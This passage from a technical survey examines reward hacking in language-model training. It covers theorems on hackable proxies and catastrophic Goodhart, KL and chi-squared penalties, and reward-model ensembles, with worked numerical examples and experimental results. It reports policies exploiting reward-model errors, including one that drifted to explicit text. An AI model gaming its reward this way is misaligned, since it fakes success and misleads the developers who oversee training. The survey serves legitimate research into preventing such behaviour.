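The proof relies on being able to change a policy slightly in every direction, which a finite set of policies doesn't allow. If the policy in the example can only choose a, b or c outright, the proxy is safe, because it ranks those three policies correctly. A proxy that assigns 1, 1 and 0 to a, b and c is also safe, because it treats a and b as equal but never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

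Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the first tie is the unhackable proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. Suppose, for example, that there are only two actions, and the three available policies choose the first action always, never or half the time. Any reward that makes two of these policies tie makes all three tie, so that reward is trivial.

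The theorem technically applies to neural networks, because computers store their weights with limited precision and a network can therefore represent only finitely many policies. But it shows only that some safe proxy exists, and there is no reason to think that training on human comparisons would produce it.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem rules out any useful simplification of the true reward over all stochastic policies. A simplification is a proxy that turns some differences between policies into ties, but never reverses an order or separates tied policies. Designers might hope to get a safe proxy of this kind by leaving things out of the true reward. For a finite set of policies, a useful simplification always exists if no two policies tie under the true reward and the visit counts don't all lie on one line. If many policies tie, there may be none, because a simplification has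 to preserve every existing tie.

Even with a finite set of policies, a proxy that leaves out part of the true reward can be hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

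Ignoring differences in importance has similar risks. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is safe. If the last room is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the last one, which is worth more than both together. Whether the proxy is safe depends on the true values, which the designer was trying to avoid specifying.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

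The theorem compares pairs of policies but doesn't cover how training would move from one to the other. In the three-action example, the usual ways of optimizing the proxy never raise it at the expense of the true value. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it always keeps the best action it has drawn. Changing the action probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises the true value. Both methods end at "always a", which is the best policy.

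If the policy in this example gives all three actions some probability and changes in a random direction that raises the proxy, the change has about a 6% chance of lowering the true value. In general, this chance is the angle between the two rewards, after subtracting each one's average, divided by 180 degrees. The angle here is 11 degrees.

The possible harm is limited too. Multiplying the proxy by two thirds gives 2, 0.67 and 0, which matches the true reward except that it undervalues b by 1/3. No change that raises the proxy can therefore lower the true value by more than 1/3, out of a possible range of 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest a more tolerant definition, which would count only reversals that lower the true value by more than some fixed amount. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

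Skalse and colleagues' definition is also symmetric, so a proxy that undervalues some excellent behavior counts as hackable even if training would never have found that behavior. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They are more concerned about simple good behavior that earns little proxy reward. A policy might learn such behavior early, leading developers to trust the proxy, and then abandon the behavior as training continues.

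The theorem is compatible with Leike and colleagues' argument that a reward function with no exploits exists. Their function makes good behavior optimal, but it need not rank all the worse policies correctly. For example, suppose only action a is acceptable, and the proxy scores a as 1 and anything else as 0. This proxy is hackable, because a policy that switches from always choosing b to choosing a 10% of the time and c 90% of the time raises its score from 0 to 0.1 while its true value falls from 1 to 0.2. But a policy that reaches the highest possible score always chooses a. Removing reward hacking from a fully optimized policy is therefore a weaker requirement than making the proxy unhackable.

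Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to this weaker requirement. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the states and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. The three-action proxy passes this test for any base policy, since optimizing it leads to the best action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guarantee that, with a repaired reward, the final policy does at least as well as the reference policy, and they point out that this rules out reward hacking in this sense.

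A proxy that ranks the wrong option first is more dangerous. Suppose the true rewards for a, b and c are 1, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 3, 2 and 0. Starting from equal probabilities, the fastest way to raise the average proxy reward is to take probability from c, giving most of it to a and some to b. This also raises the average true reward, from 1 to 1.4, by the time c's probability reaches zero and the policy chooses a 60% of the time and b 40%. After that, the policy can raise the proxy reward only by moving probability from b to a, which lowers the true reward until it is back to 1. This is the same kind of rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, and it happens here with no change in the proxy's accuracy.

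In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) tested a cautious rule for stopping training before the true reward starts to fall. The rule prevented a fall in every case they tried, which is good evidence that reward hacking can be contained in small environments. But it stopped training too early, losing an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. To use the rule, a developer who can't measure the true reward would also need to know roughly how far the proxy departs from it.

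### Features the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about how much harm optimizing a proxy can do. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the proxy depends on only some of them. The attributes all draw on the same limited resources, so a system that keeps increasing one must eventually reduce another.

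One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of the squares of these four attributes can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement.

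Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. These starting values are invented, and for simplicity no attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is useful at first, because the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement. Each further gain requires giving up more diversity and well-being, and by the end people are worse off than before the system started.

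The loss in this example is limited because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives three conditions under which optimization eventually pushes the true value below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. First, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy ignores must be able to fall far enough. Third, the system must keep optimizing the same proxy until the proxy's value is as high as the system can make it.

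This theorem is the clearest theoretical support for the relocation view's claim that the harm can be serious, but it applies only to attributes the reward model can't detect at all. A reward model can easily have such gaps. One trained on one-second clips has no information about whether a boat finishes the race, and one trained on raters' impressions of an answer may have none about whether its sources exist. If a neglected attribute can't fall very far, or doesn't compete with the rewarded ones, the theorem gives no reason to expect serious harm.

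*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar assumption to argue that reward hacking is a "structural inevitability". It draws on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that workers with several tasks shift their effort toward the ones their employer can measure. The comparison explains why a policy would neglect what its reward model can't measure. It doesn't by itself show that the result is worse than having no policy, because employers can still benefit from workers who neglect unmeasured tasks.

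Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a suitable proxy rises only when the true value does, provided the system leaves unchanged every attribute the proxy omits. This condition is hard to meet in practice, because the designers would have to protect attributes they may not have thought of.

Another solution is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, people look at the state of the world and choose a new proxy or switch the system off. The proxy should contain the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the example, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the designers should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round improves the true value if the system doesn't change the world too quickly and doesn't waste resources. Without the assumption about waste, people can't guarantee a better result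 than they would get by switching the system off at once, which gains nothing.

Online feedback worked in Atari under similar conditions. The proof also assumes that people know which attributes matter most at each point and that the system doesn't interfere with the updates.

### Small average errors and large losses

Reward models more often respond to the right features inaccurately than ignore them. Small errors guarantee small losses if the errors are small everywhere. If the proxy is within e of the true reward for every action in a one-step problem, no change that raises the proxy can lower the true value by more than 2e. Reward hacking would then be fully contained, with a limit on the loss stated in advance.

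Training doesn't provide such a limit, because it reduces only the average error on the answers in the dataset. Fluri, Lang and colleagues studied this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), whose subtitle is "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is the true value lost by following a policy instead of the best one. Fluri and colleagues divide this loss by the difference between the best and worst possible values, so that 0 is the best result and 1 the worst (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026).

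In the earlier toy case with 1,000 equally likely answers, the reward model's average error is only about 0.011, but fully optimizing against it gives a normalized regret of 1.

A low enough average error does limit the loss from full optimization, but how low it must be depends on how rare the rarest answer is. If every answer makes up at least a fraction p of the data, the loss can't exceed the average error divided by p. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 in the toy case, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. A language model can produce so many different answers that p is practically zero, which makes the guarantee useless.

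Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove how little error in a proxy is enough for a catastrophe. Their world has a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. A test guarantees that the proxy is exactly right on all but a certain fraction of the states. They call a proxy catastrophic if every optimizer, as it becomes more powerful, drives the true value toward its minimum.

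If no state has a true value of 1, the maximum, a single error in the proxy is enough to lead a powerful optimizer to a bad outcome. In one example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, diverting one is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which train it is, and diverting both causes a crash, worth 0. A proxy could value the first three outcomes correctly but give the crash a value of 1, and a powerful optimizer would then cause the crash.

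The result is less bleak if some states are perfect. In a world with 100 states, ten of them perfect, a proxy needs at least eleven errors to be catastrophic, because it must underrate all ten perfect states and overrate the worst one. With fewer errors, a perfect state can at least tie for the highest score, and the outcome depends on how the optimizer breaks ties. This gives some support to the containment view, because many prompts have more than one excellent answer. But the result only holds if scores are capped at 1. Most reward models have no maximum score, so a single error can put a terrible answer above every excellent one.

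These theorems cover every proxy that passes the test, no matter how unlikely training is to produce it. A real reward model's errors are not chosen to do as much damage as possible. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee based on accuracy alone, but they don't imply that a typical reward model will fail.

Cross and colleagues also note a 2026 criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell by the philosopher Neth, who argued that proxies that respond to every attribute, but too simply, deserve study as well. They give a condition under which such proxies can be catastrophic too. Their preferred remedy is to limit optimization, for instance with a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the toy case, picking at random from the top 10% of answers would earn an average true reward of about 0.85, while always taking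 the top answer would earn 0.

### Highly capable agents

An agent that plans ahead can exploit errors in its own predictions as well as errors in its reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' theorem to these predictions. If the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, and errors in its model of the environment change how those policies rank, then some change of policy will look better in the model but be worse in reality.

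The same paper also proves a limit on the damage. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the predicted probability of any set of next states is never wrong by more than δ. If the agent plans no more than about 1 + 1/√δ steps ahead, the model can't rate one policy more than 1 point above another that is actually more than 1 point better. With errors of at most 1%, that is 11 steps. With errors of at most 0.01%, it is 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far requires predictions a hundred times as accurate. The proof requires the error bound to hold in every state, including states the agent has never visited.

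*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for a fixed proxy, which rewards outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. The paper assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than the present, because the present already reflects a lot of human effort. It proves that under conditions like these, optimizing almost any such proxy tends to end in catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behavior is safe in this setting because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

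The argument depends on information being scarce. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so 30,000 comparisons provide at most 30,000 bits, which seems very little for describing human preferences. But the reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people value. That information should count too, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it is enough, which has to be tested empirically.

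The results support the relocation view's prediction that sufficiently strong optimization of a fixed reward model ends badly. They also support containment, because Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces better outcomes than having no agent. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists, but a developer would still have to find it without being able to measure the true reward.

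## Whether KL penalties contain the problem

Language-model developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is more likely to score answers accurately. The penalty can contain reward hacking if exploits are rare under the starting policy and the developer sets its strength well, but it discourages good answers along with bad ones.

### The penalized objective

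Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty when they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human comparisons. They took the idea from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. Instead of the reward model's score r(y) for an answer y, the policy receives

r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the answer's probability under the policy and π₀(y) its probability under the starting policy. The penalty weight λ sets how much each nat costs. If λ is 0.1, for example, an answer that has become a hundred times as likely loses 0.46. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence.

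Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since raters judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vividly descriptive. Without the penalty, a policy trained to write positive text produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

However, staying close to natural language did not make the content good. A coding mistake once made the policy seek low ratings while the KL penalty still kept its output close to ordinary text. Raters were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

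The best policy under this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the starting policy toward high-reward answers. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, but a language model gives almost every string some probability, so this rules out very little.

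Only the ratio r/λ matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting policy's answers. Even so, runs with the same λ sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. In some experiments they adjusted λ during training to reach a target divergence, such as 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text.

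### A rare exploit and a better answer

Suppose a flawed answer has a starting probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it 5 points above ordinary answers. Its weight relative to ordinary answers becomes 10⁻⁶ × exp(5/λ). At λ = 1 this weight is about 0.00015, so the policy gives the flawed answer about once in 6,700 attempts. At λ = 0.2 the weight is about 72,000, and the policy gives almost nothing else. The flawed answer becomes as likely as all the ordinary answers combined around λ = 0.36, where exp(5/λ) reaches a million.

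A limit on KL divergence would have to be fairly tight to keep a policy from favoring a rare flawed answer. If the reference model gives that answer one time in a million, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. A limit of 10 nats would still let the policy give it about 76% of the time.

Adding a better answer with a starting probability of 1% shows the drawback of a strong penalty. This answer scores 2 points above ordinary answers and really is that much better. The flawed answer is no better than an ordinary one. The table shows the best policy at each λ, with ordinary answers worth 0.

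| λ | Share of better answer | Share of flawed answer | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.01% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 1.4% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 54% | 10% | 1.57 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 66% | 3.91 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 4.99 | 0.01 |

At λ = 1, the penalty contains the exploit but also prevents most of the improvement. The best value of λ is about 0.375, which gives an average true reward of 1.13 out of a possible 2. The developer couldn't find this value by watching the score, because the score keeps rising as λ falls.

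### The penalty as a way of stopping early

Gao and colleagues tested whether the penalty does more than limit how far the policy moves. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty weights. The gold score depended only on how many nats the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping an unpenalized run early.

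At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. This widened the gap between the two, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments. The gap may widen because a penalized policy learns to gain as much proxy score as it can per nat of KL divergence, and gains that require less divergence are no more likely to be real.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). PPO, the algorithm they used, also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though they didn't know why.

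Stopping early can still be very useful. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and scored it with a gold reward model. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it slightly to 16.81. But they chose the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

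### Errors with heavy tails

In the worked case, the flawed answer scored only 5 points too high. If some errors are far larger, a policy can raise its average score greatly by making them very slightly more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen whenever the scores of the starting policy's answers have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

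For example, suppose the reward model overrates an answer by more than t with probability 1/t³. The average error among those answers is then 1.5t. Now suppose a new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

| t | Chance under starting policy | Chance under new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
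| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

As the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, the gain in score stays the same. In the last row, the policy behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes. Replacing 10/t with a larger fraction could make the gain arbitrarily large. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, achieving a gain of 10 in this way would require a KL divergence of nearly 10 nats, however large t was.

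Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove that it applies to language models if the reward depends only on the finished text. Under slightly stronger assumptions, it also happens without a KL penalty, when a system picks at random among answers that score above a threshold and the threshold keeps rising.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. If the errors and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight λ approaches zero. A developer could then weaken the penalty as far as they liked and still end up with a better policy.

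To find out which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random word fragments, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

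They also searched for the strings that the larger model scores highest. The best one found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and was extremely unlikely under the chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average score. A KL penalty would easily deter that. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

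Even with heavy tails, training may never find the policies in the theorem. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, which could let the true reward grow too. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL divergence. Once the average score is large, the policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its other answers. Capping the score rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it causes problems when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to avoid huge losses.

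The light tails also make Gao and colleagues' results harder to explain, because light-tailed, independent errors should not produce overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but is noisy about middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest-scoring answers are still middling ones with large positive errors. Selecting harder for score therefore never raises true reward above the middling range. A KL penalty can't correct this, because it doesn't depend on where the reward model is noisy.

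### Penalizing rare answers more heavily

One weakness of KL divergence is that it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, averaging π(y)/π₀(y) over the policy's answers and subtracting 1. A policy that always gives an answer that was originally one in a million has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999,999.

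Penalizing chi-squared divergence also works for many heavy-tailed error distributions. In the three rows of the table above, chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so it rises as KL divergence falls. It has the same weakness as KL divergence only if the tail is so heavy that the errors have infinite variance.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true reward that uses this measure. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

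true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

If r is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 1.5, the bound guarantees a true gain of about 0.7 at a chi-squared divergence of 4. At a divergence of 25, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. Developers can estimate the correlation from judgments of the starting policy's answers, but they can't estimate a trained policy's true reward that way. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can make the bound positive, but a developer who achieves a positive bound knows that the policy has improved.

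In tasks with many steps, the theorem holds only if the divergence accounts for both how often the policy visits each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only what the policies do in each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the starting policy by that measure, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

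The table gives median true rewards from five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher numbers are better, and each column has its own scale.

| Training | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on choices | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
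| KL penalty on situations and choices | −48.9 | −11.73 | same as on choices |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices | −47.6 | −11.17 | same as on choices |
| Trained on true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | not tried |

In insulin dosing, most of the improvement came from including the situations in the penalty, and switching from KL to chi-squared divergence made little difference. For the chatbot, the switch added only 0.13, less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic experiment, every penalized policy avoided the collapse, but the penalties kept them all well below what training on the true reward achieved.

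It is also harder to penalize a policy for the situations it reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't directly calculate how far those situations diverged from the reference policy's, so they trained another network to estimate the divergence by telling the two policies' behavior apart. A policy might learn to exploit that network's errors too.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies chi-squared divergence to DPO. DPO uses the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) as its implicit reward, and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under χPO can make an answer at most about 1 + R/λ times as likely as before, compared with up to exp(R/λ) times under a KL penalty. With R = 5 and λ = 0.2, the limit is about 26 times under χPO and 72 billion times under a KL penalty.

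In the earlier case with a better and a flawed answer, the best policy under χPO's combined penalty at λ = 0.02 gives the better answer about 93% of the time and the flawed one about 0.02% of the time. No KL penalty on its own could get the better answer above about 56%. Chi-squared divergence works well here because the flawed answer started out 10,000 times rarer than the better one.

If both had started at 1%, neither penalty would have favored the better answer, because each penalty depends only on an answer's probabilities under the two policies. Padding and flattery are common in ordinary text, so this limit matters in practice. Conversely, when an excellent answer is as rare as an exploit, a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit will suppress the excellent answer too.

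Huang, Zhan and colleagues also prove that, with n comparisons, the policy χPO learns falls short of any other policy π by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over answers drawn from π. χPO can therefore match any policy whose answers the data cover well. Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the policy that the data cover worst. This difference is evidence that some overoptimization comes from using the data badly rather than from having too little of it.

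However, the guarantee is weak in absolute terms because it includes a factor of e²ᴿ. When R = 5, this factor is about 22,000, and canceling it alone would take nearly 500 million comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also say it is unclear how a developer could choose the best λ from the data.

### Recent training practice

The KL penalty is still standard when a reward model supplies the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says training on human feedback typically includes it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls it "ubiquitous" in reinforcement learning for language models more generally.

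Researchers disagree more about whether to keep the KL penalty when training on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several recent papers that argue for dropping it, on the grounds that a policy naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. Those arguments are weaker for learned rewards, which have more errors for the policy to exploit.

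*APO* (2025) compares models trained to reason about images and text with and without the KL penalty. Without it, the model learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks at first, but its performance later declined. The penalty made improvement slower but steadier and led to better results on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting, so the result supports using the penalty but doesn't show that it prevents reward hacking.

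Some researchers have tried to make the penalty restrict exploration less by applying it more selectively. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty by how certain the starting policy was at each step, so the new policy can explore more freely where the old one was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems. With a learned reward, it could also remove protection where it is most needed, because the reward model may be least accurate on unfamiliar text.

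*ARMOR* (2026) tests a KL penalty at the stage of training where overoptimization begins, with divergence measured from the best policy so far. The penalty didn't stop the policy from abandoning valid ways of solving problems. KL divergence rises sharply when a policy gives answers that the reference policy considered unlikely, but only slightly when it drops answers that the reference policy gave. If a policy dropped half of the reference policy's answers, by probability, and kept the rest in proportion, the divergence would be only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. Raising the penalty's weight to 1 restrained all changes to the policy alike.

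Another change is to measure the distance from a more recent version of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty but reports that it can come to dominate training, shrinking the updates more and more, so it replaces the reference policy with a recent copy from time to time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same at regular intervals to keep the policy from changing too fast.

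Resetting the reference between stages makes the penalty much less useful for containing reward hacking. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies an answer's weight by exp(r/λ), so k stages with penalty coefficient λ produce the same policy as one stage with λ/k. The flawed answer that stayed rare at λ = 1 would take over by the fifth stage, as it did at λ = 0.2. A developer who resets the reference can still limit how quickly the policy changes, but needs fresh judgments or some other check to keep it from gradually adopting an exploit.

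## Whether ensembles and sturdier reward models remove it

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but does not correct the reward model's errors. Other methods are meant to make the reward model itself harder to exploit. The most common is an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models. In one of McKinney and colleagues' grids, averaging five reward models was enough to stop new agents from failing.

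A repaired reward model can do well on old comparisons and still fail once a policy trains against it. For each method, it therefore matters whether anyone has trained a new policy against the repaired model, and for how long.

### How disagreement exposes a mistake

Separately trained reward models tend to agree about answers like those in their training data, because the same comparisons constrain all of them. On unfamiliar answers, their scores depend more on chance differences in training, such as random starting weights. If the models disagree about an answer, at least one is wrong, and a cautious scoring rule can give that answer a lower score.

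Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁ to rₖ of k reward models:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k.
- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores.
- Mean minus a variance penalty: the mean minus c times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The weight c sets how much disagreement costs.

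Suppose three reward models score four answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 9, 1, 0 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.7 | −4.8 |
| Bad, overrated by all three | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Excellent, underrated by one model | 8, 7, 1 | 5.3 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

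The mean ranks the answer with scores of 9, 1 and 0 above the acceptable one, so a policy could still exploit a single faulty model. The minimum and both variance penalties reject that answer. No rule catches the shared mistake, because all three models agree. The minimum and the heavier variance penalty are too cautious in the last row, where they reject an excellent answer because one model scored it too low.

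The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. If one model scored every answer 10 points higher than the others, its score would almost never be the minimum, so even its relatively low scores would rarely affect the result. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

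### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better answer in pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters learned from those labels. Each ensemble had five proxies, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. The five differed only in the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the training examples. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time.

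In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance produced no visible overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. Compared with the average for single reward models, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels.

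Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 training steps, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

The researchers also tracked how much the five models disagreed during training. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about two and a half times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. This supports the explanation of why ensembles work, since a policy that exploits one model's errors should move toward answers the models disagree on.

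Larger reward models and more data improved the results further, so an ensemble adds to those gains. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but a fifth usually made little difference.

Coste and colleagues trained policies on rewards from ensembles, and their results are good evidence that ensembles can limit overoptimization. The results are weaker evidence that ensembles remove it, because training stopped after a fixed number of steps and reinforcement learning still needed a KL penalty.

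### Errors that every member shares

Fine-tuning five copies of one language model may not produce very different reward models. To find out how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and which part of the pretraining text they were trained on. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times to compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They trained most of the reward models on human comparisons.

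The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they did not.

Shared pretraining also hid errors. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave was 2.21 higher than for a single draw. Reward models with different pretraining put the improvement at only 1.68, which suggests that the first model overestimated it by at least 0.53. Models with the same pretraining as the first put it at 1.96, which revealed less than half of that overestimate.

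More varied ensembles of reward models picked better summaries. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked from 64 sampled summaries, its picks beat summaries from the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%.

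The next table shows the larger reward model's scores for policies trained by reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores. The second row of each pair has a weaker KL penalty, and a lower score there than in the first row is a sign of overoptimization.

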